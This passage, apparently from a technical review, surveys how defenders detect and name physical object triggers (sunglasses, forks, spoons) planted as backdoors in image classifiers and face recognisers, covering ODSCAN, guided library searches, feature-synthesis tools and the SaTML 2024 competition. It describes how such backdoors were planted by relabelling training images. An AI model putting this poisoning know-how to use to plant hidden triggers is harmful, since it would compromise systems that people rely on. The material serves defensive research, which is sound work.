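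The scanner first places random patches on or near objects and keeps the five class pairs for which the model's output shifts most towards a wrong class. For each pair, it optimises a trigger against all the nearby boxes, then gradually concentrates on those that respond. It flags the model if the trigger works on at least 60% of the images and the model's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8.

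On models from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN caught 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 95%, compared with 56–62% for four adapted inversion methods. In the competition, it placed second in one round and first in the other, where its AUC was 0.926 and the next best entry's was 0.763. It took about seven minutes per model.

In a test on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, restricting the outline to a polygon raised the number of backdoors ODSCAN found from six to 11. But this advantage depends on knowing roughly what the trigger looks like. ODSCAN normally searches within a square 6% as wide as the picture, because the competition's triggers were mostly 5–10% as wide. With a square 25% as wide, it found only three of the 12 backdoors. A defender looking for sunglasses would need a larger search area, and could lose much of the method's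 accuracy.

ODSCAN can also reconstruct triggers that aren't polygons. When the researchers planted a hollow circle and a traffic sign as triggers, ODSCAN found a pattern resembling each, and both patterns worked on every test image. The researchers gave it the correct target class in advance, so this tested reconstruction, not detection.

### Two ordinary objects together

The closest these methods have come to object triggers is a backdoor that activates when two ordinary objects appear in the same scene. For example, when a traffic light and a traffic sign appear together, the object detector might label the traffic light as a bus. The attacker plants this backdoor by changing only the labels.

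Cheng and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in two types of object detector, using randomly chosen pairs of objects. Some backdoors made the model mislabel an object, and others made it report one that wasn't there. ODSCAN correctly classified every model in three of the four combinations of detector and backdoor type, and 95% of the models in the fourth. Shen and colleagues ran a smaller test of Django on five clean and five backdoored models and got an AUC of 0.9.

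In both cases, the researchers explain that one object acts as the trigger for an attack on the other, and that the scanner reconstructs a pattern resembling the first. The search used pixels and still found an ordinary object, which supports the argument that a single view of an object can be enough to expose the backdoor.

But these objects were much easier than clothing. Both tests used the competition's synthetic street scenes, in which the organisers had placed computer-generated traffic signs. A traffic sign is flat, rigid and brightly coloured, and every copy has the same design. A bandana folds differently each time someone ties it, and an outline with eight adjustable numbers can't follow those folds. The object detectors had also learned to recognise the trigger objects as separate classes, whereas a face recogniser has no class for sunglasses.

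## Can a defender find the trigger by trying real objects?

A company that suspects that an accessory is the trigger can paste pictures of sunglasses, hats and other ordinary objects onto clean photographs and check whether any of them makes the model assign nearly everyone to the same class. Unlike reconstructing the trigger from pixels, this confines the search to objects that an attacker could plausibly wear or carry.

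Searches with few such limits can fail completely. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) ran ODSCAN with no information about the trigger's size, shape or style. ODSCAN recovered no meaningful trigger and classified every model as clean, even with 100 optimisation steps instead of 30. The test was also harsh because the attacks affected whole scenes, while ODSCAN is designed for attacks that change one class into another.

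The simplest way to try objects is brute force. Suppose the company has pictures of 151 objects and 200 clean photographs, and tries each object at 100 positions and five sizes. The model then has to process

$$151\times100\times5\times200=15{,}100{,}000$$

pictures. At 10,000 pictures a second, this takes about 25 minutes. The company needs only the model's answers, not its parameters, and each answer covers all the employees at once, because the company can count how often every name comes up.

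Testing pairs of objects would take much longer. The 151 objects form 11,325 pairs, and each pair has 500 × 500 combinations of position and size. Testing them all would require about 566 billion pictures, which would take nearly two years at the same speed.

### Using a pixel pattern to place the objects

Raj and colleagues proposed a guided search at ICIP, an image-processing conference, in 2021, and posted the paper online in 2025. Their method first runs an inversion similar to Neural Cleanse, then uses the resulting pattern to decide where to paste each object. For one candidate class, it works as follows:

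1. Find a set of pixel changes that makes the model assign most clean photographs to the candidate class. The researchers call this the raw trigger.
2. Take an object from the library, resize it, and slide it across the raw trigger. At each position, add up the squared differences between the object's pixel values and those of the raw trigger underneath. Choose the position with the smallest total. This is called template matching.
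3. Paste the object at that position on every clean photograph. Record the fooling rate, which is the share of these photographs that the model assigns to the candidate class. Repeat for the other sizes and keep the best result.
4. Do the same for every object in the library, and rank the objects by fooling rate.

The first step solves

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell(\theta,\,x+v,\,y_t)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\Big]$$

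where *v* is the set of pixel changes, which the method adds to each clean photograph *x*. The last term penalises the total size of the changes, much as Neural Cleanse penalises large masks. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas with few edges. If 100 isolated pixels each change by one unit, every one of them differs from its four neighbours, and the total variation is 400. If the same 100 pixels form a solid square, only the border counts and the total is 40. Hats and sunglasses are closer to the square.

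Template matching may give false matches when the object is dark. The raw trigger is zero wherever it doesn't change the photograph, and black pixels are also zero. If the code follows the published description, black sunglasses would perfectly match an empty part of the raw trigger. Raj and colleagues don't report results by colour, so it is unclear whether this affected their results.

Choosing a position this way doesn't require running the model. With the numbers above, the guided search tests 151 × 5 × 200 = 151,000 pictures for one class, a hundredth of the brute-force total. The inversion goes through 200 photographs 200 times, which adds 40,000 model runs.

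However, this reduction depends on knowing the target class. The networks in the experiment recognised 1,283 people, and a defender who suspects none of them in particular has to repeat the procedure for each. That takes about 245 million pictures, sixteen times as many as brute force. A shortlist of suspicious classes from a quick inversion, like the one Wang and colleagues used to speed up Neural Cleanse, would reduce that number.

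The guided search has a clear advantage when the trigger is a combination of objects. It divides the raw trigger into regions by position and colour, one for each object. It tries library objects in one region and leaves the raw trigger in the others, where the pattern substitutes for the missing object. Without this substitute, the search would get almost no signal, because one object alone activated the two-object backdoors only 1.2% of the time. With two regions, the search tests 302,000 pictures instead of 566 billion. However, the defender has to choose the number of regions without knowing how many objects the attacker used.

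### How often the search named the right accessory

Raj and colleagues planted 50 backdoors, each triggered by a different accessory. The accessories were sunglasses, bow ties, false moustaches, hats and masks in various colours and shapes. Ten more networks had backdoors that needed two accessories together. All the networks used DeepID, a small face-recognition design with four convolutional layers.

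The defender's library also held 50 accessories similar but not identical to the attacker's, such as a different model of red sunglasses. In a second test, the researchers added 101 objects from a general picture collection. They gave the search the target class and counted a success if an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five.

| Test | Guided search | Guided search without the smoothness penalty | Brute force |
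|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 50 objects in the library | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One trigger, 151 objects in the library | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two triggers together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

In the first test, the guided search succeeded on 37 networks and brute force on 28, a gap that could partly be chance. With the larger library, the counts were 34 and 19, a more convincing gap. The 20% for pairs is two networks out of ten.

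The brute-force results are also lower than they should be. A search of every position and size would include the placements that the guided search chose, so its best object would have at least as high a fooling rate on the same photographs. But the best objects from brute force had an average fooling rate of 91.0%, compared with 94.4% for the guided search. The brute-force average fell to 90.1% when the library grew, although the larger library contained all the original objects. Brute force probably tried only a coarse or partial selection of placements. Raj and colleagues don't say how many it tried, so the comparison doesn't show how well brute force could do with more computing time.

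The middle column is the most informative about inversion because it shows a version that the researchers describe as equivalent to running Neural Cleanse and then searching the library. The raw triggers didn't have to resemble real objects, but they still helped to place the objects correctly. The overlap between the recovered object and the attacker's averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for brute force.

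The method uses the raw trigger only to choose a position, then ranks the objects by how the model responds to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the raw trigger also contains clues about what kind of object to look for. Ranking the objects by their match to the raw trigger alone would have tested this.

For faces, a defender can choose positions more easily by putting each accessory where people wear it. Raj and colleagues placed the attacker's accessories this way, with sunglasses over the eyes and hats on the head, but didn't give the defender the same rule. It would remove most of the pictures in a brute-force search, which show accessories where people don't wear them. With 50 accessories, five sizes and 200 photographs, the defender would need 50,000 pictures, which would cover every class at once. Even testing all 1,225 pairs, with five sizes for each accessory, would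 require only about 6.1 million.

The top-ranked object often fooled the network even when it was not the attacker's trigger. In the first test, the top-ranked object had a fooling rate above 80% in 92% of the networks. In the test of pairs, the top combination exceeded 80% in eight out of ten networks. One of these combinations differed slightly in colour from the attacker's and still fooled the network 99.68% of the time.

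### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

To check a whole model, Raj and colleagues repeat the guided search for every class and flag the model if any object's fooling rate exceeds a threshold. They tested this on ten clean and ten backdoored networks and got an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the threshold at 80%, the method caught 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 50% of the clean ones. It identified the attacker's target class 90% of the time.

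The 94% detection rate is an average over ten repeats, each with ten backdoored networks drawn at random from the 50, so it represents 94 detections in 100 draws. Because networks can be drawn in more than one repeat, the 100 draws would typically include only about 45 different networks. The rate is still plausible, because in 46 of the 50 networks the search had found an object that worked more than 80% of the time.

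The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The clean networks were apparently the same ten in every repeat, and five false alarms out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%. The researchers also made the clean networks by changing the size of one layer, so the two groups differed in more than the backdoor.

A false-alarm rate near 50% would make the method hard to use alone. If one face recogniser in 20 has a backdoor, only about 9% of those the method flags will be backdoored. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors in the clean networks, so a defender would also have to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary correlation.

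### Missing objects and artificial pictures

Searching a library of objects can expose a backdoor only if the library contains the trigger or an object similar enough to activate the same backdoor. How similar the object must be depends on the model. A library of hats and headbands could have exposed the bandana backdoors that Wenger and colleagues planted, but exposing their sunglasses backdoors would have required a pair nearly identical to the trigger pair. Dao and colleagues tested objects worn in similar places, such as headbands in place of hats or sunglasses, and found that backdoored models were sensitive to these substitutes too.

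Raj and colleagues always gave the defender accessories of the same five types that the attacker used. They didn't try the harder test of looking for a hat backdoor with no hats in the library. The library also lacked tattoos, stickers and tape, which had all been triggers in the earlier face study.

Outside face recognition, it is harder to decide which objects belong in a library. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the conference version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searches image collections for objects that could serve as triggers. A defender could test those objects first, but would miss a new object that an attacker brought in.

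The guided search also pastes each object at the same position in every photograph. This suited the experiment, which used photographs of aligned faces. It may also suit many real face recognisers, because they often crop the face before classifying it, as Dao and colleagues did. In general photographs, a fixed position has the same weakness as a fixed mask.

All the triggers in the experiment were pasted in digitally, so the networks had learned from the same kind of picture that the defender used to test them. In practice, a defender may face a backdoor trained on photographs of real sunglasses, and the test works only if that backdoor also responds to pasted ones. Most of the evidence is about the reverse case, where a backdoor trained on digital objects responds to real ones. *SecureGaze* (2025) studied a model that estimates where a person is looking, with a backdoor trained on digitally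 added white tape. When people wore real tape, the model's estimates were 8 to 18 times closer to the attacker's chosen direction than without it. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that backdoors trained on computer-generated pictures of objects responded to photographs of real ones. Backdoors trained on real objects may also respond to pasted ones, but one trained on real sunglasses could depend on shadows or reflections that a flat paste lacks.

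### Image generators and 3D rendering

More realistic pictures could reduce this problem. An image generator can draw a person wearing sunglasses with suitable shadows, and a 3D renderer can turn the head and move the lights. The people in the pictures can be invented strangers rather than employees. If the backdoor works on anyone, a backdoored recogniser should identify every stranger in the right sunglasses as the director, while a clean one would probably match them to many different people.

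*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a rendering system for finding weaknesses other than backdoors in image classifiers. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings and chooses what to vary, such as pose, size, background or lighting. The system then renders many combinations and records the classifier's predictions. A defender could use it to test the same sunglasses under many of the conditions that a flat picture can't reproduce.

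To check their renderings against reality, the researchers chose five rendered scenes of each object that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then photographed the real object in the same arrangements in a physical room. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, 85% of the time. It had been trained on real photographs, as a defender's classifier would be. Agreement tended to be higher for objects such as a bowl or a sandal than for metallic ones such as a hammer, so a cloth bandana may be easier to simulate than mirrored sunglasses.

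In *3DB*, replacing the surfaces of ordinary objects with animal skins reduced accuracy by 90–95% on pictures that the classifier had previously got right. A rendered bandana with the wrong print might therefore fail to activate a backdoor. Some backgrounds also made the classifier detect objects that weren't there, such as a traffic light on an empty pavement. The defender should therefore render each scene with and without the candidate object, to separate the object's effect from the background's.

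A defender could also let a language model choose the objects instead of drawing them from a fixed library. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that works this way, but doesn't test it on backdoors. A language model proposes a visual feature that might affect a classifier's score, then generates or edits pictures to test the proposal. Once it reaches an answer, the system generates new pictures with and without the feature. If the scores don't differ enough, it tries again, for up to ten rounds.

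The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each of which combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score when a chosen feature was absent. For example, one lowered a bird's score unless there was a beach behind it. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from earlier automated methods did. In a small extra test, SAIA found both features in four of five models that required two together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. When either feature was enough alone, it found both in only one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

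The two-feature result suggests that SAIA might find backdoors that need a hat and a bow tie together, but an attacker's trigger may be harder to guess than a beach behind a bird. SAIA did worse on models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men, and the researchers suspect that associations the language model had learned narrowed its guesses. One of SAIA's tools also retrieves the highest-scoring pictures from an existing collection, which won't help if nobody in the collection wears the trigger. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a newer one might guess better.

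*DISTIL* (2025) searches for backdoors with an image generator, without a library or a language model. It starts from random noise and turns it into a candidate trigger step by step, using the suspect classifier to steer each step towards the target class. The paper reports accuracy up to 7.1% higher than competing methods on BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks, and a 9.4% improvement on backdoored object detectors. BackdoorBench consists of digital edits, so that result doesn't establish whether the generator would produce a recognisable bandana. It also runs a separate search for each ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for a ten-person recogniser and more than 1.6 million for one with 1,283 people.

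Other recent methods use a picture the defender already has of the trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses models trained on both images and text to spot suspicious accessories in the photographs given to a face recogniser. In one experiment, *Test Time Backdoor Detection* (2025) cuts a trigger, a dog and a person out of their pictures and pastes them onto new backgrounds to compare how confidently object detectors recognise each one. Both methods could help the company once someone wearing the sunglasses has come to the door, but it can't use either to choose which accessories to test before it installs the recogniser.

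## Can interpretability tools help people name the trigger object?

Interpretability tools show people what a model has learned. Some of them produce pictures of whatever pushes a model towards a chosen class. If the company suspected that the director's class had a backdoor, it could run such a tool on that class and have someone check whether the pictures look like an accessory. It wouldn't need a library of objects or a rule about how small a trigger's mask should be.

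Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, used nine tools to draw possible triggers, and asked 1,000 people what the drawings resembled.

### Twelve backdoors in one classifier

Casper and colleagues put 12 backdoors into a ResNet50, a common network design, that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Four backdoors had patch triggers, four had object triggers, and four had style triggers, which change the look of the whole picture to resemble, for example, jellybeans or wood grain. They chose the target classes at random, so the pairings of trigger and target are odd.

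| Object trigger | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Spoonbill (a wading bird) | 42.8% |

They planted the object triggers by relabelling existing pictures, much as Wenger and colleagues had done with jeans and chairs. To plant the fork backdoor, for example, they used another model to find photographs with forks in them, relabelled these as "cicada", and trained the classifier for two more passes through the data. They relabelled about one in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, which put roughly 850 pictures of forks in the same class as about 1,300 real cicadas. After they had planted the backdoors, the model's accuracy on clean pictures was 2.9 percentage points lower.

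The patch backdoors needed only half as many poisoned images and worked 92–98% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers set the fork finder's threshold to produce the number of images they wanted. Images with less obvious forks would then have kept their correct labels, which would have taught the model to ignore those forks.

Such unreliable triggers are hard for Neural Cleanse to find, but most of the tools in this test set no minimum success rate for a trigger. They search for the images that push the model most strongly towards the target class, and a person then interprets those images.

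### Drawing a trigger

The researchers used TABOR, the version of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties, to represent pixel-space inversion. They first reproduced its published results on small patches and then adjusted its settings for ImageNet.

Feature visualisation needs no clean photographs. It starts from a random image and changes all of it to raise the activation of one neuron, such as the output neuron for "cicada". The researchers tried two ways of representing the image, as a sum of waves (the Fourier version) and as the output of a small pattern-drawing network (the CPPN version). They also visualised ten neurons in the layer before the output, chosen by doubling each neuron's activation in turn and finding which ones most raised the network's output for the target class.

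An adversarial patch is a square of pixels that the optimiser adjusts while pasting it onto many photographs, at random positions and with random distortions. This process is similar to the averaged search described earlier, except that the patch's shape is fixed and the penalty favours smooth patterns instead of small masks.

Robust feature-level adversaries use the same pasting procedure, but an image generator draws the patch. The generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures. Leaving out some regularising terms, the search solves

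$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\ell\big(\theta,\;\operatorname{paste}(x,\,\tau G_\delta),\;y_t\big)\Big]$$

where *G*<sub>δ</sub> is the picture that the generator draws when the optimiser changes its inner activations by δ, and τ is a random distortion and position. As before, *x* is a clean photograph and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the target class.

The optimiser can no longer set each pixel separately. A change in δ changes a larger feature, such as a texture, an outline or a part of an object, so scattered dots are hard to produce. The search will also have difficulty finding any trigger that the generator can't produce, so a generator trained without images of bandanas would be a poor choice for checking a face recogniser.

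This version makes one patch at a time. Casper and colleagues added a second version that retrains the generator itself so that it can produce many different patches quickly.

Their other new method, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), replaces the drawings with photographs. It works as follows:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the target class with the generator.
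2. Run them through the suspect model and record the activations in the layer before the output. Do the same for a collection of 265,457 ordinary pictures.
3. Give less weight to activations that differ widely among the synthetic patches, and to patches that worked badly.
4. Choose the 300 ordinary pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any that the model already considers likely members of the target class.
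5. Paste each of these onto 50 photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the model's confidence in the target class most.

The last step requires 15,000 pasted pictures, whereas trying the whole collection on 50 photographs would require more than 13 million. SNAFUE can only find objects that are in the collection, and it may miss some of those. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, only two reached the final ten.

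The researchers also tried saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer. These tools need a picture containing the trigger, which someone inspecting a finished model doesn't have. Even with pictures containing patch triggers, only one of the 16 tools, occlusion, consistently marked the patch better than a simple edge detector did. Occlusion covers part of the picture and records how the answer changes.

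### Scores on the object triggers

Each of the first nine surveys went to 100 people and covered one tool. For every trigger, participants saw ten pictures produced by the tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth survey showed the pictures from all nine tools together. The percentages below are the shares of participants who chose correctly.

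| Tool | Fork | Apple | Sandwich | Donut | Mean, four objects | Mean, all 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 1% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 6% | 6% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, target class, Fourier | 10% | 4% | 11% | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 39% | 47% | 29% | 17% | 33% | 24% |
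| Feature visualisation, target class, CPPN | 83% | 69% | 25% | 4% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversary, one patch at a time | 98% | 61% | 99% | 61% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 1% | 96% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 71% | 97% | 96% | 45% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 88% | 94% | 96% | 45% | 81% | 49% |

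With the best single tool, people identified object triggers 80% of the time on average, compared with 51% for patches and 12% for styles, even though objects were by far the least reliable at activating the backdoor. The researchers' summary that no tool helped people to identify triggers more than half of the time is true of the 12 triggers together, but not of objects alone.

TABOR didn't help participants name the same objects. They averaged 9%, which is below chance, and the researchers describe its pictures as essentially random noise. Participants had to choose an answer even when nothing fit, and they don't choose at random in that situation, so a vague picture can push scores above or below chance. The researchers suspect that this is why TABOR did fairly well on some of the style triggers.

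For these triggers, restricting what the search could draw seems to have mattered more than making it tolerate movement. The adversarial patch method uses free pixels, but it moves and distorts the pattern throughout the search so that the result can't depend on one exact position. This was enough to make the fork recognisable, but it barely helped with the other three objects. When a generator replaced the free pixels and the pasting procedure stayed similar, at least 61% of participants recognised each object.

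Individual scores are less reliable than the averages. The two feature-level methods are closely related, but 98% of people recognised the fork from one and 1% from the other. With 100 people per survey, the standard error of each score is at most five percentage points, but that reflects only differences between people. They all saw the same ten pictures, and a second run of the tool might have produced better or worse ones.

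The low attack success rates may have mattered little because the generator can exaggerate the trigger's features. In an ordinary photograph, the fork may be small and half hidden by food, but the generator can fill a patch with tines, and the pasting procedure keeps them visible.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that can score how well a phrase fits an image. CLIP's average confidence in the correct answer was no higher than 21% for any tool. People did better, but they are slower and more expensive, which matters if a model has hundreds of classes to check.

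### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat their record of 49% on the same model. The contest was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and ran from September 2023 to March 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each entry supplied ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers showed them to 100 new participants.

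The winning entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record. It extends the method that retrains an image generator by adding a penalty for patches that resemble the target class. Without this penalty, the generator could learn to draw the target class itself, such as cicadas.

RFLA-Gen2 also compares the suspect model with a clean one. Planting a backdoor can make a model confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger. For example, if a model starts mistaking ladles for cicadas, the trigger may be a piece of cutlery. For each patch drawn for an object trigger, the method checks whether the model's prediction is among the newly confused classes.

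FEUD came second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' page. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built it from three existing kinds of tool:

1. Optimise a small patch that sends pictures to the target class, with penalties for rough patterns and for resembling the target class. In the published code, the user supplies five pictures of the target class to define that resemblance.
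2. Run the patch through a captioning program based on CLIP to get a description in words.
3. Give the patch and the description to a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps, to make a realistic version.

The captions were good for three of the four trigger objects. Moore and Shriver, two of its developers, report captions that describe a fork on a plate for the fork, three donuts in a bag for the donut, and a hamburger with lettuce and tomato for the sandwich. The caption for the apple describes someone holding a blue and green object.

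FEUD's last stage makes both good and bad guesses look convincing. For elephant skin, one of the style triggers, the caption mentions a plate of food with a banana. A diffusion model can draw a clear banana from that caption, but the picture is no longer evidence about the classifier. A defender using this method should paste the finished picture onto clean photographs and check that the classifier still outputs the target class. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver calls the work "still very experimental".

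Prototype Generation, which came fourth, is a form of feature visualisation. It optimises the pixels of a whole image, using random shifts and distortions to discourage adversarial patterns. Its developers put few other limits on the image, because a generator can produce something that looks sensible but that the model never learned. The method also rewards variety among the images it produces for each class.

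The strongest features for a target class are usually its ordinary ones, which makes the trigger hard to find. A picture that maximises the "cicada" score will mostly show wings, because the model has learned from many real cicadas. The developers changed the objective to give weaker features, such as the fork used as a trigger, more chance to appear. They report that wings still tended to appear before forks, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

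### Ranking words instead of drawing pictures

TextCAVs, the third-placed entry, takes a list of words and estimates how strongly each one pushes the model towards a class, rather than producing pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) explain the calculation in *TextCAVs*.

CLIP converts both words and pictures into lists of numbers, so that "fork" and a photograph of a fork get similar lists. The numbers in the suspect model's activations mean something different. Nicolson and colleagues therefore run the same pictures through both models and train a linear map, *h*, that converts CLIP's numbers into the suspect model's activations. They train a second map in the opposite direction and penalise the pair if converting numbers one way and then back changes them. They apply this penalty to words as well as pictures, because *h* has to work on words later.

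If Ψ(*c*) is CLIP's list of numbers for the word *c*, then *h*(Ψ(*c*)) is the direction in which that word should move the suspect model's activations. Only one linear layer separates those activations from the class scores. The model's sensitivity to the word is therefore a single dot product,

$$S_{c,t}=w_t\cdot h\big(\Psi(c)\big)$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the set of weights connecting the activations to the score of class *t*. A positive value means that adding a little of the concept raises the score.

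Sorting words by this number alone would give a list of insects for "cicada". In the competition, Nicolson removed such words by subtracting the sensitivity of a clean ImageNet model. Suppose "insect" scores 6.0 in the suspect model and 5.9 in the clean one, while "fork" scores 2.5 and 0.2. "Insect" ranks first by the suspect model's scores, but "fork" ranks first after the subtraction, with a difference of 2.3 compared with 0.1. Nicolson got the word list by asking a language model for words related to each ImageNet class.

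Once the map exists, testing a new word against every class takes almost no time. A list of 5,000 words and 1,000 classes requires five million dot products, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. The company could add "bandana" or "moustache" to its list as soon as someone thought of it.

However, the map may be unreliable for the objects that matter most. It learns how the recogniser's activations respond to sunglasses only from pictures that contain them. If the clean staff photographs contain none, the first part of the training can't teach the map which activations match the word "sunglasses". In their ImageNet experiment, Nicolson and colleagues trained the maps on a fifth of the training set, roughly 250,000 varied photographs, many of which would contain ordinary household objects. The company could reduce this problem by adding public pictures of people wearing accessories.

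### Four secret triggers

The organisers had hidden four more object triggers in the model and offered $1,000 for each, to be shared among the entrants who identified it. Each entrant had one guess per trigger and could use any method. This was a stricter test than the surveys because entrants had no list of options to choose from. The backdoors were also a little weaker than the published ones.

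| Entry | Lawn mower (24.2%) | Drum (32.2%) | Coho salmon (17.6%) | Punching bag (40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
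| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

The column headings give each target class and its attack success rate. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Weaker backdoors were no harder to identify in this small set. The chair trigger worked on fewer than one in five pictures, but four of the five entries named it, while only three named the potted plant.

Prototype Generation optimises pixel values directly, without an image generator or library, yet its developers correctly recognised three household objects in the results. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that works and uses the size of that change to decide whether a backdoor exists, while Prototype Generation does neither. This suggests that a search over pixels with a different objective can recover visible traces of an object trigger.

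With SNAFUE, only one of the four guesses about the secret triggers was correct, which is surprising given its 77% average on the published objects. At that rate, one or fewer would be correct about 4% of the time. The comparison is rough because one entrant made all four guesses, but the surveys' list of options may explain part of the difference. Boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum, so two of the wrong guesses are probably ordinary features of the target class. The wrong options in the surveys were objects similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, so someone who saw boxing gloves in the pictures could not have chosen them.

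### What the participants already knew

In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that various methods have helped people rediscover all the patch and object triggers. This conclusion is well supported for object triggers, but people found them under conditions that a company inspecting a face recogniser would not have.

The survey participants knew that a backdoor existed and which class it targeted. No question covered a class without a backdoor, and none offered "no trigger" as an answer. The tests therefore measure how well people can name a trigger they know exists, but not how often they would see one in pictures produced for a clean class.

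Whether the method is practical would depend on that second rate. The model had 16 target classes, including the four secret ones, and 984 others. Checking ten pictures from every class would mean looking at 10,000 pictures. If people thought they saw an out-of-place object in 5% of the clean classes, they would raise about 49 false alarms, three times the number of real backdoors. The 50% false-alarm rate in the experiment by Raj and colleagues suggests that the problem can be even larger.

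The entrants also knew the answers for 12 other triggers in the same model, four of them objects, so they could adjust a method until it showed a known trigger such as the fork, and then apply it to the secret classes. The four known objects (fork, apple, sandwich and donut) and the four secret triggers are all object classes in the COCO dataset. An entrant who noticed that the known objects were COCO classes could have picked guesses from that short list, though nothing in the published descriptions suggests that anyone did.

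RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs were the only entries to name all four secret triggers, and the only ones to use a clean model for comparison. The other three got seven of their 12 guesses right. Five entries are too few to separate the effect of the clean model from the skill of the entrants, but the comparison was probably a large advantage. The organisers had made the backdoored model by briefly retraining an ordinary ResNet50, and clean ImageNet versions of that network are freely available, so most differences between the two models would have come from the backdoors.

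The company might be in a similar position if its supplier had adapted a public face recogniser. But the supplier would also have replaced the final layer and trained the model on the company's staff, and both changes would create harmless differences between the two models. If the supplier had trained the model from scratch, the company would have no closely related model to compare it with.

### Working without some of these aids

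An experiment on chest X-rays gives some idea of how TextCAVs works without a clean model. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise several conditions, including atelectasis, a collapsed lung. They trained a second version after removing from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device, so the model could learn to predict atelectasis from the device.

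They ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by the model's sensitivity to them and looked at the top 50 for each condition. In the biased model, 44 of the 50 sentences for atelectasis (a collapsed lung) referred to devices, compared with 13 in the ordinary model. Only 4% of the biased model's atelectasis sentences were about the condition itself, compared with 76% to 100% for the other four labels, so atelectasis stands out even without the ordinary model for comparison.

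Finding the device was easier than finding a fork, because every training picture of atelectasis (collapsed lung) contained a device, whereas the relabelled forks made up only about 40% of the cicada class. Atelectasis also had the lowest share of relevant sentences in the ordinary model, at 56%, so a defender would need to know roughly how low that share can be in a normal class. A person also had to know enough about lungs to judge which sentences were relevant.

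The image-generator search in *DISTIL*, which appeared after the competition, needs neither clean images nor a known target class. At each step, it changes the image in the direction that most increases

$$\log\frac{f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x)}{f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x)}$$

where *f* is the suspect model's probability for the suspected target class in the numerator and for the original class in the denominator. It also adds fresh random noise before every step, which makes it harder for the search to rely on a delicate arrangement of pixels. *DISTIL* argues that searches over all possible pixel values give no assurance that the result is more than an adversarial pattern. TABOR's noisy pictures of forks support that criticism.

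However, DISTIL's accuracy figures measure whether a program can recognise a backdoored model, not whether people can name the object from the reconstructed trigger.

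## Can a planted object trigger be told apart from an ordinary learned correlation?

Suppose the company finds that adding sunglasses to almost anyone's photograph makes its face recogniser output "director". An attacker may have planted that link, but a clean model could also have learned it if the director wears sunglasses in most of his training photographs. Classifiers often learn correlations like this, such as forks with food or snow with huskies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the example of cows and grass. Researchers use the term "natural trigger" for a feature that works like a trigger in a clean model.

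### Backdoors as ordinary features

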